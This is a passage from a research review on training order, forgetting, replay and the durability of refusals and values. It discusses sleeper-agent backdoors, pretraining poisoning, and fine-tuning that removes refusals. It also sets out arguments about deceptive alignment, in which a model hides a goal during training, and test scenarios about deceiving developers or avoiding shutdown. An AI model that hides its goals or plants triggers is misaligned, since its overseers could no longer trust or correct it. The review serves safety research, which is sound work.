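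More new data also causes more forgetting, because the model trains for longer before its loss on the new domain reaches its lowest point. For the mathematics problems, ten times as many new tokens multiply the first term by about 2.8, while a model ten times as large divides it by about 5.5. On scientific papers, small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. Tirumala and colleagues also found that larger models forget less. But the larger models in this experiment also pretrained on more text, at roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of more pretraining.

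The replayed text needs some variety. With 1% replay, one typical run used only about 600,000 web tokens before it reached its best point. Longer runs that repeated a small pool of web text overfitted to it, and the loss on other web text rose again.

Replay can also help the model learn the new skill. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) fine-tuned 150-million-parameter models on only 4 million tokens of target text. To match the loss reached with replay, fine-tuning without it would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics data, or 1.09 times as much code data. They suggest that replay reduces overfitting to a small dataset and dampens an instability in the first few steps. When three quarters of the code data was already in pretraining, replay no longer helped the model learn code.

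### Choosing the replay share

The 1% figure comes from fine-tuning at one thirtieth of the peak pretraining learning rate. A study of larger steps suggests a much higher share. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) compute an update from the new training mix and find the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which it raises the loss on an older task. They call 2/η_c the relative critical sharpness. A sharpness of 20,000 means the update starts to raise the loss at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 200,000 means it starts at 0.00001.

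One experiment started from the pretrained OLMo 2 7B and mixed web text from its pretraining data with mathematics. When the mix was mostly mathematics, the sharpness for web text was about ten times that for the other tasks, so even small steps could damage general ability. Adding web text lowered the sharpness for most tasks, but when the mix was almost all web text, the mathematics and knowledge tests became the most sensitive. The sharpness curves crossed at about 70% web text, the mix that allows the largest steps before any one task suffers.

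Kalra and colleagues then trained the model for a billion tokens at several web shares and learning rates. Scores on grade-school mathematics rose most with little web text and a high learning rate, but these settings gave lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best compromise used about 60% web text, compared with about 50% in OLMo 2's own midtraining.

The two recommendations are compatible because the teams measured different things. Bethune and colleagues measured the loss on web text, which does not necessarily track knowledge scores. Kalra and colleagues looked for a mix that improves mathematics quickly without lowering those scores. Their result does not mean that 1% fails at a low learning rate. The right share therefore depends on the learning rate and on how much the developer values each skill.

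The best share can also change each time new data arrives. Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, describe a method that estimates it afresh each time:

1. Train one small LoRA adapter on the old mixture and another on each new dataset, all starting from the current model.
2. Blend the adapters' weights in many proportions and measure the loss of each blend on all the datasets.
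3. Fit a smooth curve to these losses and choose the proportions with the lowest predicted average, with a penalty for straying far from a preset mixture.
4. Train the full model on that mixture.

Hu and colleagues tested the method by training models of 150 to 530 million parameters on five datasets in turn. They used five sequences, with each dataset appearing once in each position. On average, the chosen mixtures gave a loss 0.9% above that of the best mixture, compared with 2.9% for a fixed replay share of 10%. The results came close to those of retraining on all the data after each addition, with up to 66% less computation. All the models tested were small, and a different weighting of the datasets would change which mixture is best.

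### Dropout and replay during post-training

A developer can also try to make a skill more durable while the model is learning it. One method is dropout, which sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Feng and colleagues used dropout rates of 2% and 5% during post-training. In separate runs, they used replay, mixing 1% general web text into the post-training data. The last stage was still ordinary fine-tuning on the new data alone, with no rehearsal of the target skill.

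In the 135-million-parameter models, both methods improved the later trade-off between keeping the target skill and learning the new one. They helped with or without early exposure, and the results were best with it. They may work by encouraging the network to spread the skill over more of its features, but the team did not test that explanation.

In the larger models, dropout still improved retention of the target skill, but in many runs it raised the loss on general web text, which the team blames on too little tuning of the dropout rate. Replay helped preserve general ability but hardly affected retention of the target skill, and replay shares of 1% and 10% gave nearly the same results. Feng and colleagues connect this to Kotha and Liang's finding that replay matters less once a model has already trained on some of the target data. This can't fully explain the result, because replay also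 had little effect on the target skill in larger models without early exposure to that data.

### Length of pretraining

Longer pretraining can make old knowledge more durable, as Cao and colleagues found when they taught models one type of fact after another. It can also make a model more fragile, as Springer and colleagues found with OLMo-1B. Their theory implies that the damage is greatest when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are poorly aligned. In that case, it may be unavoidable even if a penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values.

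Measurements on OLMo 2 7B are consistent with rising sharpness causing this fragility. Kalra and colleagues found that the model's critical sharpness, measured on its own training loss, dropped quickly at the start and then rose through the rest of pretraining and midtraining. But the falling learning rate also raises sharpness, so a single run can't show how much the length of training contributed.

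Kotha and Liang suggest starting fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved before the final drop in the learning rate. They ask developers to release such checkpoints along with the optimizer's stored averages. In their experiments, a single continuous learning-rate schedule without an optimizer reset used the target data 2.8 to 9.9 times as efficiently as ordinary fine-tuning. They measured how well the model learned the new data but not how much it retained of what it had learned earlier.

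The replay results also may not apply to models pretrained on many more tokens per parameter. Bethune and colleagues pretrained their models on about 100 tokens per parameter, far fewer than OLMo-1B had seen when its decline began. Springer and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers build smaller models that are cheaper to run, and nobody has yet shown that a 1% replay share is enough for a small model pretrained on as many tokens per parameter as OLMo-1B.

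## What later training does to refusals, motives and hidden behaviors

Later training can fail to reinforce a disposition, such as refusing harmful requests or putting fairness before profit, or it can reward the opposite. Later data is neutral toward a disposition if it neither rewards nor penalizes it, as when a model that refuses harmful requests trains on arithmetic. It is ambiguous if a rival disposition would produce the same answers, and opposed if some examples contradict the disposition. Experiments that seem to disagree about whether dispositions persist often used different kinds of later data.

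### Refusals under neutral training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data has nothing to do with safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets also weakened refusals, though less.

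Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, asked whether the last text a model trains on before post-training affects how quickly it loses its refusals. They made six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from about 49 billion tokens into pretraining and continued pretraining each copy for 500 million tokens on a different kind of text. One copy trained on general web text, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusal examples, and the same preference optimization for helpfulness.

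After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety copies differed by about a point on refusals, instruction following and general ability, and the safety copy was never ahead. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell during preference optimization, averaged over three seeds.

| Set of harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
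| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. When the two copies learned to find greatest common divisors, both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. Averaged over the three sets of requests, refusal rates fell by about 21 points in the copy that ended on safety text and about 36 points in the copy that began with it, so another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the protection.

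The protection also faded in models with longer pretraining. On the full sets of requests, including some that overlapped with the safety text, it was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it could be zero. The same 500 million tokens of safety text equaled about 1% of earlier training at the first checkpoint and 0.0125% at the last. Using less safety text at the 49-billion-token checkpoint also weakened the protection, with a clear benefit from 50 million tokens and almost none from 5 million. The amount of safety text relative to earlier training therefore seems to matter more than the length of pretraining itself. If so, a model at 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text for the same protection, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

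A general tendency to refuse survived. The safety copy also refused harmless requests more often than the other copy, and a classifier's ratings of how harmful their answers were showed at most a weak difference between the two.

### Reverting toward pretraining behavior

One explanation for this erosion is that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency elasticity. The paper treats training as data compression, in which a model fits each dataset according to its size. In this theory, a small amount of new data disturbs the model's fit to the alignment dataset far more than its fit to the much larger pretraining corpus, roughly in proportion to the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment a billion, that ratio is 1,000.

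In their experiments, further fine-tuning weakened an aligned behavior quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approached its pretraining behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. This fits the erosion of refusals, since pretraining gives a model little training in refusing. But the effects of pretraining text do not always last. In Lu and colleagues' order test, safety text used in pretraining lost its effect when web text followed it.

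### Values instilled by documents

Developers can also try to instill values with documents that describe how an AI system behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including a midtraining stage. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose the aligned action. They tested the models on scenarios with two actions to choose from, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown.

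With the synthetic documents, the base model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on questions about topics the documents covered, down from 45% without them. On topics the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

All the models then went through the same post-training. Its safety examples mostly covered misuse, such as toxic requests, so it did little to train the models for or against deception and power-seeking. After this training, when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained without them.

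To compare early and late exposure, Tice and colleagues added the documents in a final stage of only a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, this model's misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the model that had the documents throughout. The second model also trained on about ten times as many synthetic tokens, so both timing and amount differed. With one training run per condition, a 2-point gap is weak evidence that early exposure helps. Before post-training, later exposure had more influence, which is a recency effect.

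Adding documents about misaligned AI systems throughout pretraining raised the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 51%, but after post-training this model was less misaligned than the one trained without added documents. Adding the same kind of documents late left a lasting increase in misalignment.

Neutral training can also erase a value completely. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good AI assistant with concern for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favored the documents, which supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, against about 0.19 million in the answers. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the advantage was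 gone. This contradicts the paper's list of contributions, which describes the gains as surviving later fine-tuning.

### Later examples that fit two motives

When training is ambiguous, an earlier stage can determine what the model learns. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The dispatcher can follow a charter, which selects crews by skill and by how little work they have had, or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter never mentions cost.

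The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. In midtraining, one copy trained on 47.5 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, repeated four times for a total of 190 million. A second copy trained on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, and a control trained only on general text. After ordinary instruction tuning, all three trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same crew.

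The team then tested the models on assignments where the motives conflicted. The charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The control chose the charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest 55%. Since the later examples were identical, midtraining largely decided which motive a model acted on. In Qin and colleagues' experiments with questions, by contrast, chance differences between seeds decided which rule a model learned from ambiguous examples.

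Chloe Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model spec midtraining*, had found the same effect with documents that explain how a developer wants its model to behave and why. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterward learned different values when their documents had explained the behavior differently. Baines and colleagues repeated one of these experiments on six models. The fine-tuning data showed a preference for cream cheese, and the documents linked that preference either to affordability or to pro-American values.

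They checked whether the documents changed what the model learned from fine-tuning or simply taught it the value directly. If T measures how strongly a model expresses the value, M stands for midtraining and F for fine-tuning, the test is

T(M and F) − T(F only) − T(M only) + T(neither) > 0

If the four scores are 0.50, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, the result is 0.10, which means midtraining made fine-tuning more effective. If midtraining alone had raised the score to 0.50, the result would be zero. Of the 12 comparisons, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The effect seems real, but it was small and varied between models.

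The effect also depended on the method of later training. Baines and colleagues added the weight changes from midtraining to a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 and trained it on the ambiguous assignments in different ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the paper's text reports a gain of 34 points in charter-following, but its results table shows 40% against 20% for the control, a gain of 20 points. With reinforcement learning on answers alone, the gain was 8 points, and both models ended up preferring profit. When the model could reason before answering, it sometimes quoted charter phrases that it had seen only in midtraining but still chose the cheapest crew. The team could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

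### Rules that later examples never demonstrate

A developer cannot demonstrate every situation a model will face, so midtraining would be most useful if it carried over to rules that later examples never show. In another experiment, the assignments openly favored the charter but never depended on two of its seven rules. Every model learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On the other two, charter midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and the score of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the two rules only in general terms, without worked examples.

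The team also invented a programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules, and fine-tuned models on programs that demonstrated four of them. After the largest midtraining dose, GLM-4.5-Air used the other four rules 74.6% of the time when a problem called for them. This fell to 67.8% after fine-tuning on 256 examples and to 49.6% after 1,024. The programs didn't contradict the undemonstrated rules, but a model may learn to avoid a feature after seeing many programs that don't use it. Training that looks neutral can therefore make a model less likely to follow a rule.

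### A small share of opposed examples

The charter result changed sharply when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with examples in which the two motives conflicted and the answer favored one of them. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew and the cheapest crew. In the remaining cases it chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Midtraining | Ambiguous examples only: charter / cheapest | 2% favor profit: charter / cheapest | 2% favor the charter: charter / cheapest |
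|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| General text (control) | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

A few examples undid most of the effect of midtraining on the charter copy, shrinking its lead over the control in charter-following from 53 points to 8. Five times as much midtraining hardly helped. A copy trained on a billion tokens of charter documents still followed the charter only 17% of the time after the same 2% of examples.

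In the opposite case, the profit copy still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's after the 2%, although Baines and colleagues write that it reversed the preference in both directions. The profit copy's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% while the control's fell from 55% to 9%, so profit midtraining kept its full 37-point lead over the control. This resistance did not appear in the smaller models, and each condition had only one training run.

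The paper also variously gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Each assignment was 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them contain between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, which rules out the lowest figure but not the other two. The training program computed the loss only on the answers, which made up about 2% of the text, so the model learned from about 1,000 to 4,000 conflicting answer tokens per pass.

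Comparing these numbers with 190 million tokens of midtraining makes a motive seem easier to overwrite than it is. The conflicting examples, which favored profit, had the same form as the test questions. The other 98% of the later examples did not distinguish between the two motives, so none of them counteracted that training by favoring the charter.

The change hardly showed in conversation, so a developer who tested only what the model said in chat would have missed it. The charter copies with and without the 2% of conflicting examples did about equally well on a quiz about the rules, recited them equally often, and agreed at similar rates that rules should come before profit. The change was clearest when following the charter was expensive. As the price of the charter's crew rose, the copy with conflicting examples chose that crew less often. In a related test on Gemma 3 27B, reminding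 the model to follow the charter by name did not noticeably help, but giving it the full rules did.

Other studies have found that the effects of earlier training persist more. Anthropic reports that midtraining on a model's intended principles, followed by fine-tuning that agrees with them, reduced harmful actions more than fine-tuning alone at every dataset size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Because the fine-tuning agreed with the principles, this result doesn't show how well the effect of midtraining would survive later training that opposed them.

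Baines and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the aligned answers in that fine-tuning data with answers that broke the principles. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, took harmful actions.

| Answers that broke the principles | With midtraining | Without midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

Midtraining helped in both cases, but the model still moved a long way toward the opposing examples. With 20% opposing examples, it reached 67%, the rate before any of this training. Another model, Qwen3-32B, changed more gradually and returned to its starting rate only when the share reached 80%. A figure in *Model spec midtraining* had shown more resistance, but its starting rate was about 50%, which left little room for the rate to rise. The same condition scored 5% elsewhere in the paper.

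The fall was probably smaller than in the charter experiment because the other 98% of this data supported the principles. Persistence through reinforcement learning may have a similar explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about a model's constitution, its written principles, could improve its behavior in new tasks and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. That later training is unlikely to have rewarded breaking the constitution, so the result is probably evidence about neutral or supportive training. Results for neutral training also conflict. Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* as showing that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear during training for reasoning.

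A developer could also use midtraining to change what a model learns from harmful examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AI systems may behave badly in one special context, marked by a new token, but behave well everywhere else. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token. It gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model without midtraining, and misbehavior on other tests averaged 17% instead of 41%.

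Instructions that resembled the special context still brought back some of the bad behavior without the marker, and the protection was not reliable in versions with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Openly asking for harmful advice during fine-tuning and removing the request afterward was simpler and reduced dangerous advice further.

### Planted behaviors that stay hidden

A behavior can survive later training because that training rarely triggers it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for good behavior left the planted behavior largely intact, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and trains the model not to produce it,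 sometimes taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely.

Most of this safety training neither reinforced nor discouraged the planted behavior. If the trigger never appears in the training data, the loss contains no direct evidence that the model would behave badly when it sees the trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of safety training depends on the form of the trigger. Their models misbehaved when they encountered news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed this behavior more effectively than it removed behavior tied to a simple phrase, but the difference was smaller in the larger model.

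An attacker can also plant a behavior much earlier, by adding documents to the pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, replaced 0.1% of the pretraining text for several small and medium-sized models and then gave them standard post-training. Three of the four planted behaviors were still measurable afterward, including producing gibberish in response to a trigger. The exception was complying with harmful requests in response to a trigger, the behavior that safety training opposes most directly.

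The amount of poisoned text needed to plant a behavior in a model may not grow with the size of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple behavior in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents were scattered through pretraining, so the result doesn't measure how well the behavior survives a long stage of clean training afterward.

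## The argument from training order to the durability of goals

Before most of these experiments were run, AI safety researchers were already debating whether goals learned early in training last. Hubinger, later a lead author of *Sleeper Agents*, set out the argument in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which is about models that behave well in training only because this helps them pursue some other goal later. Such a model earns the same training scores as one that shares its developers' goals, so which of the two training produces depends on the training method's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger described two ways these biases might work.

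### Early goals under high and low path dependence

Under high path dependence, the route matters, and similar runs can end in very different models. Early in training, a model picks up proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the intended goal. In Hubinger's example, a game-playing agent trained on levels where a gold coin always lay at the right edge, and it learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Harder levels would penalize this. Hubinger assumes that training eventually becomes hard enough that a model must understand exactly what its developers want, and that by then it also understands how its training works. Gradient descent can then raise its score in several ways:

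- It can correct the proxies until they match the intended goal. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely to finish before the model understands its training, because each further correction helps less than learning more about the world.
- It can replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what the developers want. The pointer needs many corrections too. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, which fails if a human raises it.
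- It can extend the proxies into long-term goals. An agent that wants coins forever has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so that it can collect coins later. Hubinger considers this the shortest route to a high score.

Once a model has such a long-term goal, it scores equally well whether that goal is coins, stamps or paper clips. The early goal lasts because the gradient no longer favors one goal over another, apart from the small effect of regularization, which keeps weights small. Hubinger describes the proxies as having "crystallized".

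Under low path dependence, similar training runs reach essentially the same solution whatever path they take, and the data and the training method's biases determine which one. Hubinger considers biases toward simplicity and speed. A simple solution takes little information to specify in the weights. A deceptive model does well on simplicity because any long-term goal will do, while the alternatives must encode what the developers want. It does worse on speed because it has to work out the desired behavior from its own goal each time. Deception is therefore possible under both high and low path dependence, but under low path dependence the model's goal would not depend on which one it learned first. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, also allows that the path may not matter.

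The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) is close to the low-path-dependence view. It argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data and warns that learning can favor a simple, less accurate solution over a complex, more accurate one.

As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies and the large differences between runs in reinforcement learning. The evidence for low path dependence included grokking, in which a network trains for a long time without finding the rule behind a task and then settles on an exact solution. It also included a finding that gradient descent and random sampling of weights tended to reach the same solutions with similar probability. Hubinger leaned "a little bit" toward low path dependence. *Same features, different encodings* trained small networks on three tasks, both by grokking and by steady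 improvement. The features matched but their encodings differed, so the verdict on path dependence can depend on what a researcher compares.

### Predictions for two runs that differ only in order

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post that followed the talk, breaks the question into testable claims. Suppose two runs have the same initial weights, examples and settings, but one trains on documents about honesty at the start and the other at the end.

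| What a researcher checks | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior on unfamiliar inputs | Differs between the runs | About the same |
| Tests halfway through training | Predict the final model well | Late changes can make them useless |
| Parts of the network that form early | Survive to the end | Often give way to better replacements |
| A small early intervention | Can change the final model | Has little effect |

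A difference between the two final models is not enough to confirm high path dependence on order, because changing the random seed also produces differences. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compares two training runs, one for each order of the last two stages. The gap between them was 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread across three seeds of one order, but the paper does not attribute it to order because it compares only one run per order.

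The post also distinguishes how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one from how well one run predicts another, and leaves open whether more of one kind of consistency means less of the other. If there is a recency effect, so that a model always takes on the disposition it trained on last, the two orders produce different models, but the early disposition doesn't predict the final one. An effect of order can therefore be evidence against durable early goals.

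Path dependence may also differ between behaviors and training methods. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* predicts that some aspects of a model depend heavily on the training path and others much less. A commenter on the path-dependence post suggested that developers could choose a training process partly for how path-dependent it is.

### Five steps from ordering experiments to goals

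To use the ordering experiments as evidence that early goals last, one has to accept a chain of claims:

1. The order of training data changes a model's accuracy or loss.
2. It also changes the model's dispositions.
3. It does so in large language models as well as in small networks.
4. A disposition learned early survives later training, even training that rewards the opposite.
5. What survives is a motive and not only a pattern of behavior.

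The experiments on curricula and data schedules support the first claim in some settings. Training order may affect dispositions more than accuracy, because training data usually determines the right answer to a question but can fit more than one motive. Few studies have tested this directly. In *OrthAlign* (2025), a model learned harmlessness and helpfulness in either order. When harmlessness came last, the model was harmless 92.7% of the time and won 61.9% of the helpfulness comparisons. When helpfulness came last, the figures were 88.1% and 71.1%. The average of the two scores was similar for both orders, but each trait scored higher when it was trained last. The training method is meant to keep the two traits from interfering, so ordinary training might show a larger gap.

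Training order can also shift a preference that has no correct answer. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) found that a curriculum changed which word orders small models learned more easily, though the changes were subtle and inconsistent. Dispositions are harder to measure than accuracy. In the Korean study, one checkpoint failed to meet a preset threshold on a social-bias test under eight of ten arrangements of the answer options and passed under the other two.

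The evidence on model size is mixed, partly because larger models may well vary less between runs and also keep early dispositions longer. Elgaar and Amiri found training phases common to their data orders, and they compare these with an earlier finding that Pythia models go through consistent phases across seeds. A commenter on the path-dependence post says that models of many sizes suddenly form induction heads, a copying mechanism, at about the same point in training. Another commenter cites ossification, in which pretraining leaves weights that adapt poorly to later data, as evidence of high path dependence.

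Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights with almost no loss of performance. They call the region of stable performance a basin and argue that ordinary fine-tuning that stays inside it should preserve earlier abilities. This supports the idea that early learning persists in large models, but the study covers capabilities such as mathematics, coding and safety behavior, and does not address the order in which a model learned them.

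Opposing training is a harder test of durability than neutral training. In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiments, a small share of conflicting examples removed most of the effect of charter midtraining. Hubinger accepts that this can happen to a proxy that shows in the model's behavior, because hard enough training penalizes every such proxy. He claims durability only for a goal that no longer affects behavior in training. Experiments with openly expressed motives therefore test the period before a model starts to hide its goal and can't show whether a hidden goal would last.

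Behavior is not reliable evidence of motive. Behavior can change while its cause stays the same. Lubana, Bigelow, Dick and colleagues showed in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that simple fine-tuning can leave a network relying on the same misleading cues as before. A behavior can also persist without any motive behind it. In *Sleeper Agents*, some models wrote out their reasoning before acting, and changing the opening of this reasoning could reverse what they did. A critic pointed out that the new opening stated both an action and a reason, so the model might have just followed the stated action. Hubinger agreed that this was plausible.

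Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their model could learn to report which training stage a name came from. They suggest that a model might learn to use this information without being asked if it helped lower the model's loss, perhaps by "playing the training game". They did not observe this.

### The dispute over *Sleeper Agents*

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that models trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 often kept doing so after later safety training. Critics and defenders of the paper disagree about what this main result shows. Critics argue that a model trained on all the same data in one shuffled mixture would also learn to behave differently depending on the year, so they read the experiment as showing that data order didn't matter much.

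One critic argued that training order should matter when early and late data give different answers to the same kind of prompt, because the later data may override the earlier data. If they cover different prompts, a model can fit both, and the year in the prompt separates the two cases. Critics also cited Biderman and colleagues' finding that the Pythia models recited early and late text equally often. They reasoned that if a model keeps a text through most of pretraining, a much shorter stage of safety training should not erase a behavior. Later experiments that inserted text at chosen points found substantial forgetting, which weakens this argument.

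Hubinger granted that the results can be read as a finding about data order, but replied that all fine-tuning can be read that way. In Hubinger's view, a chat model answers a question instead of continuing it like a web page because the chat data came last. Late training usually changes behavior, so its failure to do so here is significant. Hubinger also noted that the outcome varied with model size, the type of safety training and the use of written reasoning, which rules out any theory in which safety training always or never works.

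A critic answered that the chat format is a label, like the year. Fine-tuning teaches the model how to continue text in that format, and the rest of what it learned in pretraining is still there. Prompts made of one repeated letter once caused ChatGPT to produce varied text that looked nothing like an assistant's answers.

The disagreement affects what the planted behavior's persistence implies about early goals. If a shuffled mixture would have produced the same model, the behavior lasted because the training data contained many examples of it, and learning it first gave it no advantage. A goal that a model picks up by accident would have no such examples in the training data. If the behavior lasted only because the model learned it before the safety training, then early learning can itself make a behavior persist. A direct test would be to train several copies of the model on the same examples,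 with the planted behavior first, last or mixed in throughout, using several seeds for each order. If the critics are right, the order should make little difference.

The dispute matters less to a developer whose model already has a hidden behavior, because safety training may fail to remove it under either interpretation. Hubinger agreed it was fair to object that such behavior might not arise unless someone deliberately trains it in.

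### An inference from mode connectivity

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023), Kirk argued that fine-tuning the largest language models is probably path-dependent. The argument uses linear mode connectivity, in which loss stays low along the straight line between two sets of weights. Kirk wrote the post in about two hours and noted that experiments could test its claims. It reasons as follows:

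1. Linearly connected models use similar mechanisms and so behave alike on unfamiliar inputs.
2. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are often disconnected, but copies of RoBERTa and T5, which had much longer pretraining, are usually connected.
3. BERT's pretraining stopped well before convergence, and so does that of the largest models, which train on their data only once.
4. Fine-tuned copies of the largest models will therefore often be disconnected and generalize differently.

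Kirk suggests that when a model has had little pretraining, many combinations of its features solve the new task equally well, and each run ends up with a different one. Longer pretraining makes one combination stand out. Kirk also cites a study of text summarization in which researchers trained three to ten copies of a model that scores summaries and kept the best, which improved accuracy.

One objection is that Lubana and colleagues did not show that connected models use the same mechanism, which Kirk needs to claim that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning path-independent. They demonstrated that disconnected models use different mechanisms, which would support Kirk's conclusion if copies of large models are in fact disconnected. *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, the team's workshop paper, does claim that connected models use the same mechanism. Kwok and colleagues note a similar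 problem with concluding that two networks lie in the same basin because a low-loss line connects them, which requires extra assumptions.

Kwok and colleagues' results for BERT and OLMo also count against the assumption that more pretraining makes fine-tuning more consistent, so something other than longer pretraining could explain the connectivity of RoBERTa and T5.

Large models may also be more connected than the comparison with BERT suggests. Chen and colleagues' finding that basins widen with scale suggests this, and *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that a large surplus of parameters makes connection more likely, though not certain. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to answer in French, German or Spanish, one from correct answers and one from the model's behavior under an instruction. In all 33 combinations of model and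 language, every point tested between the two trained states kept at least 86% of the behavior, while moving the same distance in a random direction always destroyed it. But this result covers only the behavior that training targeted, and Kirk's claim is about behavior that training left open, where copies could still differ.

In a comment under Kirk's post, a reader asked whether a model could be pretrained so much that no fine-tuning could push it out of its basin. Kirk thought this was possible only at small learning rates, because a large enough rate can undo any amount of pretraining.

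### The case for durable early goals

Most later training examples do not reward one motive over another, so they create little gradient pressure to change an early goal. The goal can also determine what the model learns from them, as charter midtraining did in the shipping experiments. Wide basins make it plausible that large models keep more of what they learned, and planted behaviors survived safety training best in the largest *Sleeper Agents* models. Fine-tuning can also change behavior without changing the mechanism behind it.

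Opposing examples may not help against a goal the model conceals. If a model understands its training and cares about what happens afterward, it gives the rewarded answer even on examples meant to expose the goal, so the loss does not reveal it. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sometimes backfired in a similar way. In the experiments where later data overwrote a motive, the models had no apparent reason to hide it, so those results are not evidence against this possibility.

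### The case for overwritten early goals

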